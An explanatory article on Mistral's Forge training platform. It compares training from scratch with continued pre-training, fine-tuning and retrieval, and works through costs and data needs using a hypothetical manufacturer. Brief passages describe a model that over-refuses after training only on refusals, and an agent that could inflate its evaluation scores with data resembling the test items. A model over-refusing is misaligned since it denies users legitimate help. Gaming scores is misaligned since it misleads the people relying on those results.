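# What Mistral Forge offers: training from scratch compared with fine-tuning and retrieval

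## What is Mistral Forge, and how do companies usually adapt a model?

Mistral Forge is a platform that companies and governments use to train AI models on their own data. Mistral, the French AI company that makes it, develops large language models, the technology behind chatbots and coding assistants, and does most of its business with companies and public bodies. Mistral's *Putting frontier AI in everyone's hands* dates the company's founding to April 2023 and names Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix as its founders. In 2026 the company raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to its *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*.

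Mistral announced Forge on 17 March 2026 at GTC, the chip company Nvidia's annual conference in San Jose. Its post "Introducing Forge" describes a system that enterprises can use to build "frontier-grade AI models grounded in their proprietary knowledge". Mistral's news feed and company timeline both date the launch to the 17th, though some coverage says Monday the 16th.

The reason for the product is simple enough. Most language models learn from public text, and a company's engineering standards, compliance rules and in-house code are not in public text. The announcement that carries this argument, reprinted in FCC Singapore's *Mistral AI Launches Forge, a Sovereign AI Solution Born from Singapore Collaboration*, also names the first six customers:

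- ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print computer chips, which had led Mistral's funding round of September 2025
- Ericsson, the Swedish telecoms equipment maker
- the European Space Agency
- Reply, an Italian consulting company
- DSO National Laboratories, Singapore's largest defence research organisation
- HTX, the Home Team Science and Technology Agency, which works for Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs

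Mistral calls these organisations partners, which doesn't show how much each had used Forge by March. Mistral's later list of customer stories, *Bringing customers to the frontier*, mentions Forge by name only in the entries for DSO and HTX.

### Weights, tokens and training

A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights, or parameters. It processes text as tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. The model uses its weights and the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the computation again to produce the next one.

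Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, and it provides most of the model's knowledge. The training program shows the model a passage, has it predict the next token, and compares the prediction with the actual next token. If the model gave that token a probability of *p*, the error is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* falls. The program then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error and repeats the process with more text. The model learns a fact indirectly, because passages containing it make some next tokens more probable than others.

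A model fresh from pre-training can continue text well but follows instructions poorly. It may answer a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text. The stages that correct this are called post-training. They include supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers; preference training, in which it learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better; and reinforcement learning, in which a reward scores the model's answers and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

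Some developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish the weights, making an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, and can change where the licence allows. Mistral is known for its open-weight models, though the licence terms differ from model to model. Small 4, released the day before Forge, has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. For the much bigger Large 4, the company planned a custom licence and a release date of 27 October 2026, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk'*. Euronews published *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) two days after that date. Open weights matter to Forge customers because nobody can continue training a model without its weights.

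Models also differ in the share of their weights they use for each token. A dense model uses all of them. In a mixture of experts (MoE), parts of the network come in many parallel copies, the "experts", each with its own weights, and a small routing component selects a few of them for each token. Mistral makes both kinds. Its Mistral 3 family of December 2025, described in the forum post *Mistral - new model released* (2025), has dense models of 3, 8 and 14 billion weights and an MoE model that uses 41 billion of its 675 billion weights at a time. Mistral gives the size of Large 4 as one trillion weights, with 49 billion active, or about one in twenty. The amount of computation per token depends mostly on the active weights, so an MoE model needs little computation for its size, although it still needs enough memory to hold all its weights.

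### Four ways to give a model company knowledge

A hypothetical manufacturer of industrial presses programs its machines in a language that nobody outside the firm has seen. Its archive holds a million documents, including manuals, fault reports and design standards. At a thousand tokens per document, that is a billion tokens. An engineer wants to know what a certain fault code means on a twenty-year-old press, and wants help rewriting the routine that triggers it. A general-purpose model's training data included neither the fault code nor the language. The manufacturer has four ways to give a model this knowledge, and it can combine them.

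With **retrieval-augmented generation (RAG)**, software searches the archive for documents relevant to the engineer's question and adds them to the model's input along with the question. The model then uses those documents to write an answer, and its weights don't change. If someone corrects the manual in the morning and the search index picks up the change, the afternoon's answers can draw on the corrected version. The private language is harder, because the model has to work out its rules from whatever snippets the search returns, and do so again for every question.

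**Fine-tuning** trains an existing model on a comparatively small set of examples. The manufacturer might prepare five thousand old routines, each paired with a rewrite that its engineers have approved. Training on these pairs changes the model's weights. A variant that needs fewer computing resources, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes those weights and trains small matrices added to the model. Afterwards the model can rewrite routines in the manufacturer's style without any examples in its input. Most of the million documents go unused because nobody has turned them into examples.

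In **continued pre-training**, the manufacturer takes an existing model and resumes next-token training on the archive. The manuals and code are the training material, so nobody has to write questions and answers. Developers usually mix in general text to limit catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on new data. The model starts with its English and general programming skill and adds the firm's vocabulary and the syntax of the private language. It normally needs some post-training before it answers questions well. HTX's Phoenix, the best-documented model to come out of Forge, was made by continuing the training of an existing Mistral model.

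**Training from scratch** means the manufacturer starts from random weights instead of an existing model. Those weights encode nothing about English or presses, and a billion tokens of manuals and fault reports are far too narrow to supply everything a general model learns, so the manufacturer would also have to assemble a large body of general text. It decides everything about the model, including which texts go in, how the private language breaks into tokens, how large the model is and whether it is dense or an MoE. Franzen reports that Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch in roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell processors, though a company's own model could be much smaller.

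VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Forge to help companies build proprietary AI models* describes the familiar pattern of the past two years as choosing a general-purpose model and fine-tuning it for a few tasks through a cloud interface. The industry analyst Patience (2026) writes in *Mistral Forge Takes Aim at RAG. But Who Actually Needs Custom Models?* that enterprises spent the previous eighteen months on retrieval systems instead. Both are probably right about different companies. In both cases, the customer starts with a model that somebody else has pre-trained and does no pre-training of its own. Patience thinks this is enough for most companies. In his view, customer service, the most popular use of generative AI in his firm's survey, needs only a general model with careful prompting or light fine-tuning.

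### "From scratch" and what Forge covers

Press coverage used the phrase "from scratch" to set Forge apart from these habits. Mistral "says it is enabling companies to train models from scratch", according to *Mistral bets on build your own AI*, a TechCrunch report reprinted by BusinessGhana. *Mistral debuts Forge to bridge enterprise AI data gap*, a dispatch from the conference, likewise describes customers building models "trained from scratch on their own proprietary data". But both articles also say that Forge draws on Mistral's library of open-weight models, including Small 4. In both, Lacroix, Mistral's chief technologist, talks about customizing small models to choose what they emphasize and what they drop. A customer who does that is starting from a finished model rather than from scratch.

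Mistral describes its customization more broadly, as ranging "from fine tuning to full pre-training", in *Custom model training*, which covers the company's training services in general and does not mention Forge. Forge's product page, *Build AI models that know your enterprise*, lists pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and LoRA, which it presents as a way to specialize models "without heavyweight retraining". By October 2026, Mistral was inviting customers on its home page, *#1 in Sovereign AI*, to start with its open-weight models and use Forge to customize them around their data. A model described only as "trained with Forge" could therefore have been lightly fine-tuned or fully pre-trained.

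The word "pre-training" causes part of the confusion. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Mistral AI Reveals Frontier-Grade AI Models for Enterprise Workflows* summarises the announcement, describing pre-training as a way for organisations to build models "by learning from large internal datasets". That could equally describe continued pre-training or training from random weights, which differ enormously in cost and in the amount of data they need. Early descriptions of Phoenix are ambiguous in the same way. Mistral wrote that Phoenix "has been pre-trained" on text relevant to Singapore, which a reader could easily take to mean that it was trained from scratch.

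Mistral uses the phrase "from scratch" too, not just journalists. Its account of the work with DSO, *Building sovereign defense AI*, says the laboratory needed to train its own multilingual models "from scratch" and run them entirely on its own premises. In it, Hai Leong Chieu, who leads language-model research in DSO's Information Division, describes a long-standing strategy to train models "from the ground up". His team had been pre-training models for years and wanted practical experience with mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which Mistral had. The two teams built an MoE model together, using development tools that Mistral "later integrated into Forge". Among the first customers, DSO is the closest to a from-scratch case, but Mistral describes training from scratch as DSO's aim and never states whether the joint model began from random weights.

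The launch coverage also misdescribes fine-tuning, which makes Forge look more different from ordinary practice than it is. The BusinessGhana article says fine-tuning and retrieval both "adapt or query" models "at runtime", meaning while someone is using them. *Mistral debuts Forge to bridge enterprise AI data gap* says both "layer data on top of an existing brain". This is a fair description of retrieval, but fine-tuning is training. It happens before anyone asks the model a question, and it changes the model's weights or, with LoRA, adds new trained ones. LoRA's added matrices do in a sense sit on top of the original model, which may be where the image comes from, but they hold learned numbers, not documents. Mistral itself contradicts the coverage by advertising fine-tuning as a way to put expert knowledge "directly into weights". If the press manufacturer fine-tuned a model and then disconnected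 the archive, the model would still rewrite routines in the house manner, whereas a model that relied on retrieval alone would behave as it did before the archive was connected.

### Mistral's case against fine-tuning interfaces

Elisa Salamanca, Mistral's head of product, made the case for Forge in an interview with VentureBeat. Mistral used to offer a fine-tuning API, which let customers submit examples and receive a fine-tuned model. It relied on supervised fine-tuning, which she called the standard of "a couple of months ago". "It gets you to a proof-of-concept state," she said, but customers have to "go beyond" that to reach their target performance. In VentureBeat's words, which are a reasonable reading of hers, the approach "fundamentally plateaus" on the hardest problems.

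She explained that "AI scientists today are not using fine-tuning APIs" and that Forge gives customers the more advanced tools that Mistral's scientists use for its flagship models. She thinks customers lack, above all, the knowledge of how to mix data, how to generate more of it, and which training settings work in practice. Open-source tools, she said, supply only generic configurations and tutorials. She conceded that existing models "can get you very far", but argued that competitors can use them too, so a company's advantage has to come from information that only it holds.

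Salamanca was criticizing interfaces that expose a single training method and few controls, which is a narrower argument than the headlines suggest. She was not criticizing fine-tuning itself, which Forge includes, and her reasoning doesn't require a company to start from random weights. The Ericsson project she described is close to the invented manufacturer's situation. Ericsson has code in an internal language that no off-the-shelf model had been trained on, and moving it to a modern language by hand took a year, with six months of onboarding for each engineer. Mistral customized Codestral, its existing coding model, for the work.

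Her other examples are harder to judge. Mistral built a model to fill in missing passages in a public institution's damaged ancient manuscripts, and Salamanca reported that it is speeding up the researchers' publications. For a hedge fund with its own quantitative programming language, Mistral helped to write custom benchmarks, then used reinforcement learning to train a model to do well on them. A model trained this way should improve on those benchmarks, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would do the fund's other work. Salamanca gave no scores for any of these projects and did not compare them with what a fine-tuning interface would have achieved on the same data. She was also promoting Forge, which replaces Mistral's own fine-tuning interface. Patience, writing a week after the launch, wanted Mistral to show that Forge is meaningfully more accurate in a customer's field than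 fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's or Google's models, at comparable or lower cost.

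## What does Forge supply at each stage of a model's life?

Mistral divides Forge into six stages: data preparation, model training, model alignment, evaluation, lifecycle management and inference (running the finished model). Only training and alignment change a model's weights. Mistral describes each feature in a sentence or two without explaining how it works, so common practice in the field is the best guide to what the software has to do. This section again uses the press manufacturer's project as its example.

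### Data preparation

Forge trains models on data the company already has, including internal documentation, codebases, structured data and operational records, according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's summary of the launch announcement. VentureBeat reports that Forge includes the pipelines Mistral developed to acquire, curate and generate data for its own models. Curation has a large effect on what the model learns. If the archive holds twelve near-identical copies of one manual, next-token training gives that manual twelve times the weight of a manual with one copy. If half of those copies contain a torque setting that the firm has since withdrawn, the model learns both the withdrawn setting and the current one.

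The product page concentrates on generating synthetic data, which is training material written by a program, usually another language model. Mistral lists three uses for it: examples in the customer's own terminology, rare situations, and cases that depend on company policy.

Suppose a certain hydraulic fault has occurred three times in twenty years. Three reports are too few for a model to learn much from, but a generator model can use them to write three hundred variants with different presses, symptoms and phrasings, each paired with a diagnosis. Or suppose a policy forbids disabling a safety guard without a safety officer's signature. The archive contains the rule but few conversations in which somebody tries to get around it. The generator can write those, with a technician in a hurry or a manager who claims to have approval by phone. It should also write harmless questions about guards,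 because a model trained only on refusals will tend to refuse whenever guards are mentioned.

The generator's mistakes go into the training data too. If one of the three reports lists the cause as a worn seal when it was a broken wire, perhaps a hundred variants repeat the wrong diagnosis, and the model learns it more firmly than it would from a single report. The three hundred variants contain no more evidence about the fault than the three reports did.

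Filtering helps if the check is independent of the generator. If 50 of 1,000 generated examples are wrong, a check that removes 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones leaves 10 wrong and 855 right, which lowers the error rate from 5% to about 1.2%. A check by the model that wrote the examples would probably do much worse, because it would make the same mistakes. The manufacturer can test generated routines by running them on a simulated press, but it can't test diagnoses that way, so an engineer has to read a sample of them. Mistral's product page doesn't describe any filter.

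The same dependence exists when a simulator generates the training data. *Mistral Crash Dynamics (Crashtral)*, a December 2026 post by Mistral AI, describes a model that predicts how a car deforms in a frontal impact. Mistral trained it on 40,000 simulations of eight vehicles and reports that its predictions match full simulations with millimetre-scale accuracy. But carmakers treat physical crash tests as the final reference, and where the simulations differ from those tests, the model has learned the same errors.

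### Training and alignment

The training stage takes the prepared text and either an existing model or random weights, and produces checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during the run. Forge supports dense and MoE models, with images and audio as well as text. It includes the tested settings, or "recipes", that Salamanca emphasised and, according to VentureBeat, methods for spreading the computation over many processors. Tested settings help because a bad choice may only become visible after weeks of computing. But settings that suited a large general model may not suit a billion tokens of press manuals, so the manufacturer would want short trial runs first.

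Alignment starts from a checkpoint and applies the post-training methods or LoRA. Mistral also lists distillation here, in which one model learns to imitate the outputs of another, usually larger, model. Distillation produces a cheaper model but, like synthetic data, passes on errors. The most common problem at this stage is that the examples or the reward capture only part of what the company wants. For example, if the manufacturer's graders prefer short rewrites, the model may drop the comments that the next engineer needs.

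### Evaluation on the customer's own measures

Mistral says Forge measures quality "against enterprise outcomes—not generic benchmarks". The aim is sensible, since no public coding test contains the manufacturer's private language. But outcomes are hard to use as tests. The manufacturer cares about how long a press stands idle after a fault, which would take months to measure for each new version and also depends on staffing and spare parts. The company therefore needs a stand-in, such as the share of past faults for which the model's first answer gives the true cause. Evaluation scores a candidate model on a set of such cases.

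The test cases have to stay out of the training data, even indirectly. If the generator used a fault report to write training examples, a test question based on the same report is no longer fair. Before generating anything, the manufacturer could set aside every report from the last six months for testing. It should also not use the same generator for both the training examples and the tests, because a model could then score well by repeating the generator's errors.

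### A regression test

Salamanca told VentureBeat about companies whose production systems crashed after a new, wordier release of the closed models they had built on. A regression suite is meant to catch this kind of problem with a fixed set of tests that a company reruns after every change to see whether anything has got worse. Mistral lists changes in data, prompts and model versions as reasons to run one.

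Suppose the manufacturer uses version 1 of its model and has trained version 2 on more code in the private language. Its suite gives these results:

| Test | Cases | Version 1 | Version 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite an old routine so that it runs correctly | 400 | 288 (72%) | 332 (83%) | +11 points |
| Name the cause of a fault code | 500 | 460 (92%) | 435 (87%) | −5 points |

Before running the tests, the manufacturer set a release rule. A new version must gain at least 5 points on the task that prompted the training and lose no more than 2 points on any older task. Version 2 fails this rule, though it would have passed one based on the average of the two percentages, which rose from 82 to 85.

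A drop of 5 points could be chance. Both versions answered the same 500 questions, so the manufacturer can check by looking at the questions only one of them got right. Suppose version 2 got 35 questions wrong that version 1 got right, and 10 right that version 1 got wrong. If the versions were equally good, each of these 45 questions would be a coin toss, and a result at least this bad for version 2 would happen about once in 8,000 tries. In a suite of 50 questions, a 5-point drop would be two or three answers, too few to tell a real loss from chance.

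The engineers then read the 35 lost answers. If most of them concern older presses, the new code has probably displaced too many fault reports in the training mix, and the engineers can put some back and train again. Or they can send coding requests to version 2 and keep version 1 for fault codes, which means running two models. The thresholds are a business decision. This firm has good reason to be strict about losses on fault codes, because a wrong diagnosis may lead a technician to dismantle the wrong part, whereas an engineer can test a bad rewrite before installing it.

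Mistral documents something similar for Studio, its product for building AI applications. The developer documentation covers test datasets, scoring functions, repeated runs to reduce random variation, and pass-or-fail goals. It does not connect any of this with Forge.

### Drift

A model's weights stay the same after release, but the questions people ask and the right answers to them change. Mistral describes drift detection as monitoring behaviour "as domains, policies, and usage evolve". For example, the manufacturer might launch a new series of presses that soon accounts for a fifth of all questions. If the model still identified the right cause for 92% of faults on the old presses but only 40% on the new ones, its overall accuracy would be 0.8 × 92 + 0.2 × 40, or 81.6%. The regression suite would still show 92%, because all its questions are about old presses.

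Software can detect this by monitoring questions for things like fault codes that weren't in the training data, or by grading a sample of live answers. Human grading is slow, so companies often use a language model instead. Studio can do this continuously on live traffic, according to Mistral's documentation. But the grading model may have as little information about the new presses as the model it grades. Repair records are a better check because they show what the technician found, though they arrive later. Mistral doesn't say which signals Forge uses or how large a change triggers an alert.

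Mistral AI's *Your domain expertise. Your custom models. In your control* describes the company's training services without naming Forge. Those services combine drift detection with retraining that includes human feedback. Retraining is not always the right response, though. If the firm changes its guard policy, answers that used to be right become wrong, and a new instruction in the prompt may be enough to correct them.

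### Versions and rollback

Mistral says Forge tracks models, datasets, training runs and configurations. A useful record of version 2 would contain the starting checkpoint, the training settings, the test scores and a fingerprint of the dataset (a short code that changes if any file does). When version 2 does worse on fault codes, the engineers can compare its record with version 1's and see, for instance, that the share of fault reports in the training data fell from 30% to 10%.

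Mistral also offers to "reproduce decisions and outputs" with a clear account of what changed and why. Version records alone can't fully deliver that, because they show which documents went into a model but not which one led to a particular answer. Repeating a training run may also produce slightly different weights, because rounding in parallel computation can depend on the order in which results arrive. Keeping the weights is therefore safer than relying on instructions for recreating them.

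Rollback means putting an earlier version of the model back into service. This can be quick if the old weights are in storage, but engineers may also have to revert the prompts, search index and surrounding software that they adjusted for the new version. Faulty routines already running on presses stay there until somebody removes them. Mistral recommends rollback for policy changes as well as regressions, which is odd, because an earlier version normally reflects an earlier policy.

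Customers of a hosted model have less choice about versions. Mistral AI's *Changelog* (2026) shows that Mistral deprecated OCR 4.0, a model that reads scanned documents, on 29 September 2026 and set its retirement for the following day. The replacement, OCR 4.1, had been available since July at the same price, so the change probably did little harm to most customers. But after the retirement date, customers who found a regression in 4.1 could not return to 4.0 on the hosted service. A Forge customer with its own copy of the weights can keep using an old version for as long as it maintains the necessary hardware and software.

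### Inference

For the last stage, when the released model answers questions, Mistral lists fast serving, enforcement of company policy and a choice of where to run the model. The page on its general training services lists some of the techniques behind fast serving, including quantization and speculative decoding. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, so a model with 14 billion weights takes up 28 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 7 gigabytes at 4 bits. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, which is faster than producing them one by one.

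Both techniques require extra work with a custom-trained model. Quantization rounds the weights, which changes the model. Mistral AI promises compression "without sacrificing reasoning integrity" but gives no measurements, so the manufacturer should run its regression suite on the compressed version that people will use. A drafting model that wasn't trained on the private language will predict it poorly, and much of the speed gain will disappear until somebody trains that model too.

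Policy enforcement at this stage is supposed to make outputs "consistently respect internal standards and controls". Mistral doesn't name the method, but a common one is a separate classifier that blocks questions and answers that break a rule. Mistral has the parts for this. It added custom guardrails to its API in March 2026 and, according to its news feed, released Shieldstral, a safety classifier with 3 billion weights, in August. Classifiers miss some violations and block some harmless answers, so consistent compliance is hard to achieve.

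### An interface for AI agents

Mistral wants AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in many steps with software tools, to do some of this work. VentureBeat reports that Forge includes interfaces through which agents, such as Mistral's own coding agent, Vibe, can start training experiments, search for good settings, schedule jobs and generate synthetic data. In March 2026, Mistral was still testing whether agents could use these interfaces to run experiments on their own. "We're already testing out how autonomous agents can actually launch training experiments," Salamanca said.

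An agent could save compute when searching for training settings. Suppose the manufacturer wants to compare three learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights), three shares of general text and three amounts of synthetic data, which makes 27 combinations. An agent could try each on 2% of the data, using about half the compute of a full run in total, and then train the best three in full. The whole search would use as much compute as about three and a half full runs instead of 27, although settings that look best early on are not always best at the end.

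The agent's choice would also depend partly on luck. If every score has an independent random error of about 2 points, the best of 27 equally good settings will look about 4 points better than it is. An agent that also generates data could raise the score by writing examples that resemble the test questions, even if no one intended it. Both problems require a final test set that the agent never sees.

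Other companies have published more about how their training agents work. Fireworks AI, which hosts and trains open models, documents an agent that inspects the customer's data, recommends a model and training method, estimates the cost and presents one plan for approval before it spends anything. Hugging Face's *We Got Claude to Fine-Tune an Open Source LLM* describes how Anthropic's Claude checks a dataset, picks the hardware and sets up a run with monitoring, switching to LoRA for models above 3 billion weights. Agent-run fine-tuning is therefore not unique to Forge, but Forge would stand out if its agents could also manage continued pre-training or training from scratch, where a mistake costs far more. Mistral's public descriptions don't mention spending limits or an approval step for such runs.

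### What Mistral has documented

Forge has no public manual. In late November 2026, Mistral AI's documentation index listed three products (Vibe, Studio and an administration panel) and had no page on Forge. The changelog has no Forge entry up to 22 October, although Mistral used it in June 2024 to announce its old fine-tuning API. The documentation now marks that API as deprecated and no longer actively supported. Customers may well receive private manuals. At launch, longform.social described Forge as available to "select enterprise partners", and on the product page Mistral invites visitors to talk to an expert.

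Several of Forge's functions do have documented counterparts in other Mistral products:

| Function | Public description for Forge | Documented counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Named on the product page | The deprecated fine-tuning API |
| Tests on the customer's own measures | One sentence | Studio's datasets, scorers and pass/fail goals |
| Drift detection | One sentence | Studio's continuous grading of live traffic |
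| Versioning and rollback | One sentence each | Studio's versions of prompts and skills, which do not cover weights |
| Policy enforcement | One sentence | Guardrails and moderation models in the API |

The public information on synthetic data and agent-run training consists of product descriptions and the launch interview. The overlap with Studio may be intentional, since Mistral tells customers on its home page to customize with Forge and deploy with Studio. Prospective customers can try Studio's evaluation tools today but would have to ask Mistral for a demonstration of Forge's.

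### Models from other developers

At launch, Forge worked only with Mistral's own models. Salamanca told VentureBeat that Mistral was building it as an open platform and that support for other open-source models was a matter of time.

Mistral has since opened its hosting service to other developers' models. In August, Kitson (2026) reported in *Mistral to host external models, GLM first* that customers would be able to use third-party open models alongside Mistral's, beginning with the GLM models of the Chinese developer Z.ai. According to Constellation Research, these run on Mistral's infrastructure under the same regional controls and service commitments as its own models. By late November, the documentation also listed a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer.

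Hosting a model takes much less work than training it, because the weights stay unchanged. Mistral AI's *Build your AI with Mistral* mentions third-party models only in connection with the API, and its one-line description of Forge doesn't specify whose models customers can train. The changelog and the documentation index don't mention training GLM or DeepSeek models either. The support that Salamanca described therefore still seems to be a plan. Open weights make it technically possible, but Mistral would have to adapt its training software and validate its recipes on architectures it didn't design.

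Forge is expanding more visibly to other kinds of Mistral model. Mistral AI plans to release Crashtral's weights in January 2027. Carmakers will then be able to work with its team through Forge to fine-tune the model on their own vehicles. The company reports that adapting Crashtral to a finer simulation mesh than any in its training data took 18 times less data than training a model from scratch. Crashtral and Timestral, which forecasts time series, belong to a group the company calls "Forged models".

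## What does it take to train a model from scratch on company data?

Training from scratch takes a great deal of text and computing time, and most companies run out of text first. The press manufacturer could afford the computing for a mid-sized language model, but its archive holds less than a hundredth of the text such a model needs.

### The procedure

The work begins with collecting and cleaning text. The manufacturer's engineers export manuals, fault reports and code, convert scans to text, and delete duplicates and personal details. Cleaning matters more here than in fine-tuning, because the model has nothing else to learn from. If the scanning software turned every letter l in the old manuals into a 1, the model will learn those misspellings.

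The engineers then build a tokenizer, which is a fixed list of tokens with rules for splitting text into them. The usual method is byte-pair encoding. A program starts with single bytes as tokens, adds the most common adjacent pair in the text to the list as a new token, and repeats this until the list is long enough, often 32,000 to 250,000 entries. An existing model comes with a tokenizer built on public text, which might split a command in the private language into five tokens. A tokenizer built on the archive could make that command a single token, so the same routine would use fewer tokens and take less computation to process. This is one of the few benefits of training from scratch that are hard to get another way. Engineers can change a trained model's tokenizer, but the weights tied to the old tokens no longer fit and need more training.

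Developers next choose the model's size and design, including the number and width of its layers and whether it is dense or MoE. The software then fills the weights with small random numbers. At this point the model has no grammar, general knowledge, reasoning ability or knowledge of the company. If asked about a fault code, it would produce a random string of word fragments. It has to learn how English sentences work, that oil flows and steel doesn't, and that a closed valve stops the flow before it can learn much about a press from a fault report.

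All of this comes from reducing one number, the next-token loss. It is the average, over a text of N tokens, of the error −log p from the first section:

L(θ) = −(1/N) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, xₜ is the token at position t, p is the probability the model assigned to that token given the tokens before it, and the sum runs over all N positions. With 32,000 tokens to choose from, an untrained model gives each a probability of about 1/32,000, so its loss is about 10.4 (using natural logarithms). Suppose that after some training it gives the three words of the instruction "replace the seal" probabilities of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.2. The errors are then 3.0, 0.7 and 1.6, and the loss is their average, about 1.8.

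The training program processes the data in batches, often of several million tokens. For each batch, it calculates how a slight change in each weight would change the loss, then adjusts the weights. A run on 140 billion tokens in batches of 4 million takes 35,000 such steps.

After that, the manufacturer has to do all the post-training itself. Besides examples about presses, it needs many thousands of ordinary ones, such as summaries, polite refusals and requests for clarification. A customer who starts with a finished Mistral model doesn't have to supply these ordinary examples, because the model has already been trained to handle such tasks.

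### How much compute, and how much text

A common rule of thumb puts the computation for a training run at

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

To predict a token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, or two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. For an MoE model, the rule uses only the active weights. It leaves out some of the computation needed to process long documents, but it's accurate enough for planning.

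For a while, the dominant rule for choosing the number of training tokens was about 20 per weight. It came from a 2022 study in which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models to find the best split of a fixed computing budget between a bigger model and more text. They concluded that the two should grow together. Their demonstration model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which used a similar amount of computation but had four times as many weights and about a fifth as much training text.

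By that ratio, a model with 7 billion weights needs 140 billion tokens, and the rule gives 6 × 7 billion × 140 billion, or about 5.9 × 10²¹ operations. A GPU, the kind of processor that developers use for training, might sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of the theoretical peak of Nvidia's H100. The run would take about 4,000 GPU-hours, or less than three days on 64 GPUs. Any large manufacturer could manage that, although trial runs and failed runs would add to the total.

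At the manufacturer's scale, data runs out long before compute does. Its archive of a million documents, at 1,000 tokens each, contains a billion tokens, or 1/140 of the amount needed. If the documents were twice as long, the archive would still contain only 1/70 of that amount. At the same ratio of tokens to weights, a billion tokens suit a model of 50 million weights, less than half the size of the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. One GPU running at the same speed would finish training that model in about 13 minutes.

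Since 2022, developers have trained models on more data per weight, which makes the shortage worse. The Chinchilla ratio minimises the cost of training, but a company also pays every time it uses the model, and a small model trained on more data is cheaper to run than a big one trained on less. In 2024 Meta trained the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per weight. In 2025 Alibaba used about 36 trillion for its Qwen3 family, which is more than 4,000 per weight for the model of similar size. Training a 7-billion-weight model at Llama 3's ratio would take about 13,000 archives like the manufacturer's and some 380,000 GPU-hours, so compute would no longer be a minor expense.

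Training on 20 tokens per weight is the best use of a fixed computing budget when text is plentiful. It is not a strict minimum, and a company with plenty of computing time but little text has a different problem.

### Stretching a small archive

The simplest remedy is to use the same text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues measured in 2023 how quickly repetition loses its value, and found that up to about four passes are almost as good as new text. In the formula that they fitted to their results, U tokens of text with R passes after the first are worth about

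U × (1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15)))

fresh tokens. Four passes over the manufacturer's archive would be worth 3.7 billion tokens. However many passes it made, the value would never rise above 16 billion, about a ninth of what the 7-billion-weight model needs. Even that is optimistic, because a model of this size would start to memorise the archive, and its predictions for new documents would get worse.

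Synthetic text is a second remedy. A language model could rewrite each manual as a dialogue, a summary and a set of exercises, turning a billion tokens into ten billion. Kang and colleagues trained more than a thousand models in 2025 to test this kind of data. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. But training only on rephrased text was no faster than training on web text, and models trained only on synthetic textbooks did notably worse in many subject areas. So the method works best for someone who already has plenty of natural text. If another model writes most of the manufacturer's training text, the new model also gets its English and general knowledge from that model, and starting with that model's weights would be cheaper.

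The remaining option is public text, which is plentiful. FineWeb, a cleaned collection of web pages that Hugging Face published in 2024, contains about 15 trillion tokens. The manufacturer could reach 140 billion tokens by adding 139 billion of these to its own 1 billion. Or it could repeat its archive seven times within the same total, so that the archive makes up 5% of the mixture.

The best recent evidence on such mixtures is *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), by a team at DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data for model developers. The team trained models with a billion weights from scratch on 200 billion tokens. Some received only general web text. For others, up to 5% of the tokens came from a specialised collection of 300 million tokens, which at 5% meant about 33 passes over the collection. The team then fine-tuned all the models on that collection and measured their loss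 on specialised text kept out of training.

| Specialised text | Reduction in loss from early mixing | Pre-training tokens saved | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-weight model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music notation | 2.0% | 1.75 times fewer | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times fewer | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times fewer | 23% |

The small reductions in loss corresponded to gains of up to 6 percentage points on a mathematics test and 4 on a music theory test. On proofs, the small model with early mixing did better than a model three times its size without it. This is probably because general text protects against memorisation. When the team fine-tuned on the specialised collection alone, the loss on unseen text began to rise after roughly five passes, whereas a model could go over the same collection dozens of times during pre-training. Repetition still did some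 harm, and the best share of specialised text was smaller for longer runs. The smallest collections worked better when introduced later in pre-training.

This helps the manufacturer only if it has already decided to pre-train. Both sides of the comparison started from the team's own models, which were trained on 200 billion tokens. An open-weight model that a customer fine-tunes may have been trained on a hundred times as much general text, and *The Finetuner's Fallacy* does not show that a small model trained from scratch would beat it. The economic argument also depends on heavy use, because the team estimates that the small model's lower running costs offset its higher training costs only after about a trillion tokens. A thousand engineers each using 200,000 tokens a day would take more than 13 years to reach that total.

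More than nine-tenths of the text would come from the same public web that Mistral and its competitors have already used. The manufacturer would be paying to teach its model what existing models have already learned. In return, it would get a custom tokenizer, control over the data and a model that sees the company's documents earlier in training. For Phoenix, HTX continued training a Mistral model instead of starting from scratch.

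### BloombergGPT and smaller successors

The best-known attempt by a company to build its own language model is BloombergGPT, which the financial data company Bloomberg described in March 2023. Bloomberg was unusually well placed to build one because it had decades of financial documents and its own machine-learning researchers. It combined 363 billion tokens of financial text with 345 billion tokens of general public text, and trained a model with about 50 billion weights on 569 billion of those tokens. Training took about 1.3 million GPU-hours.

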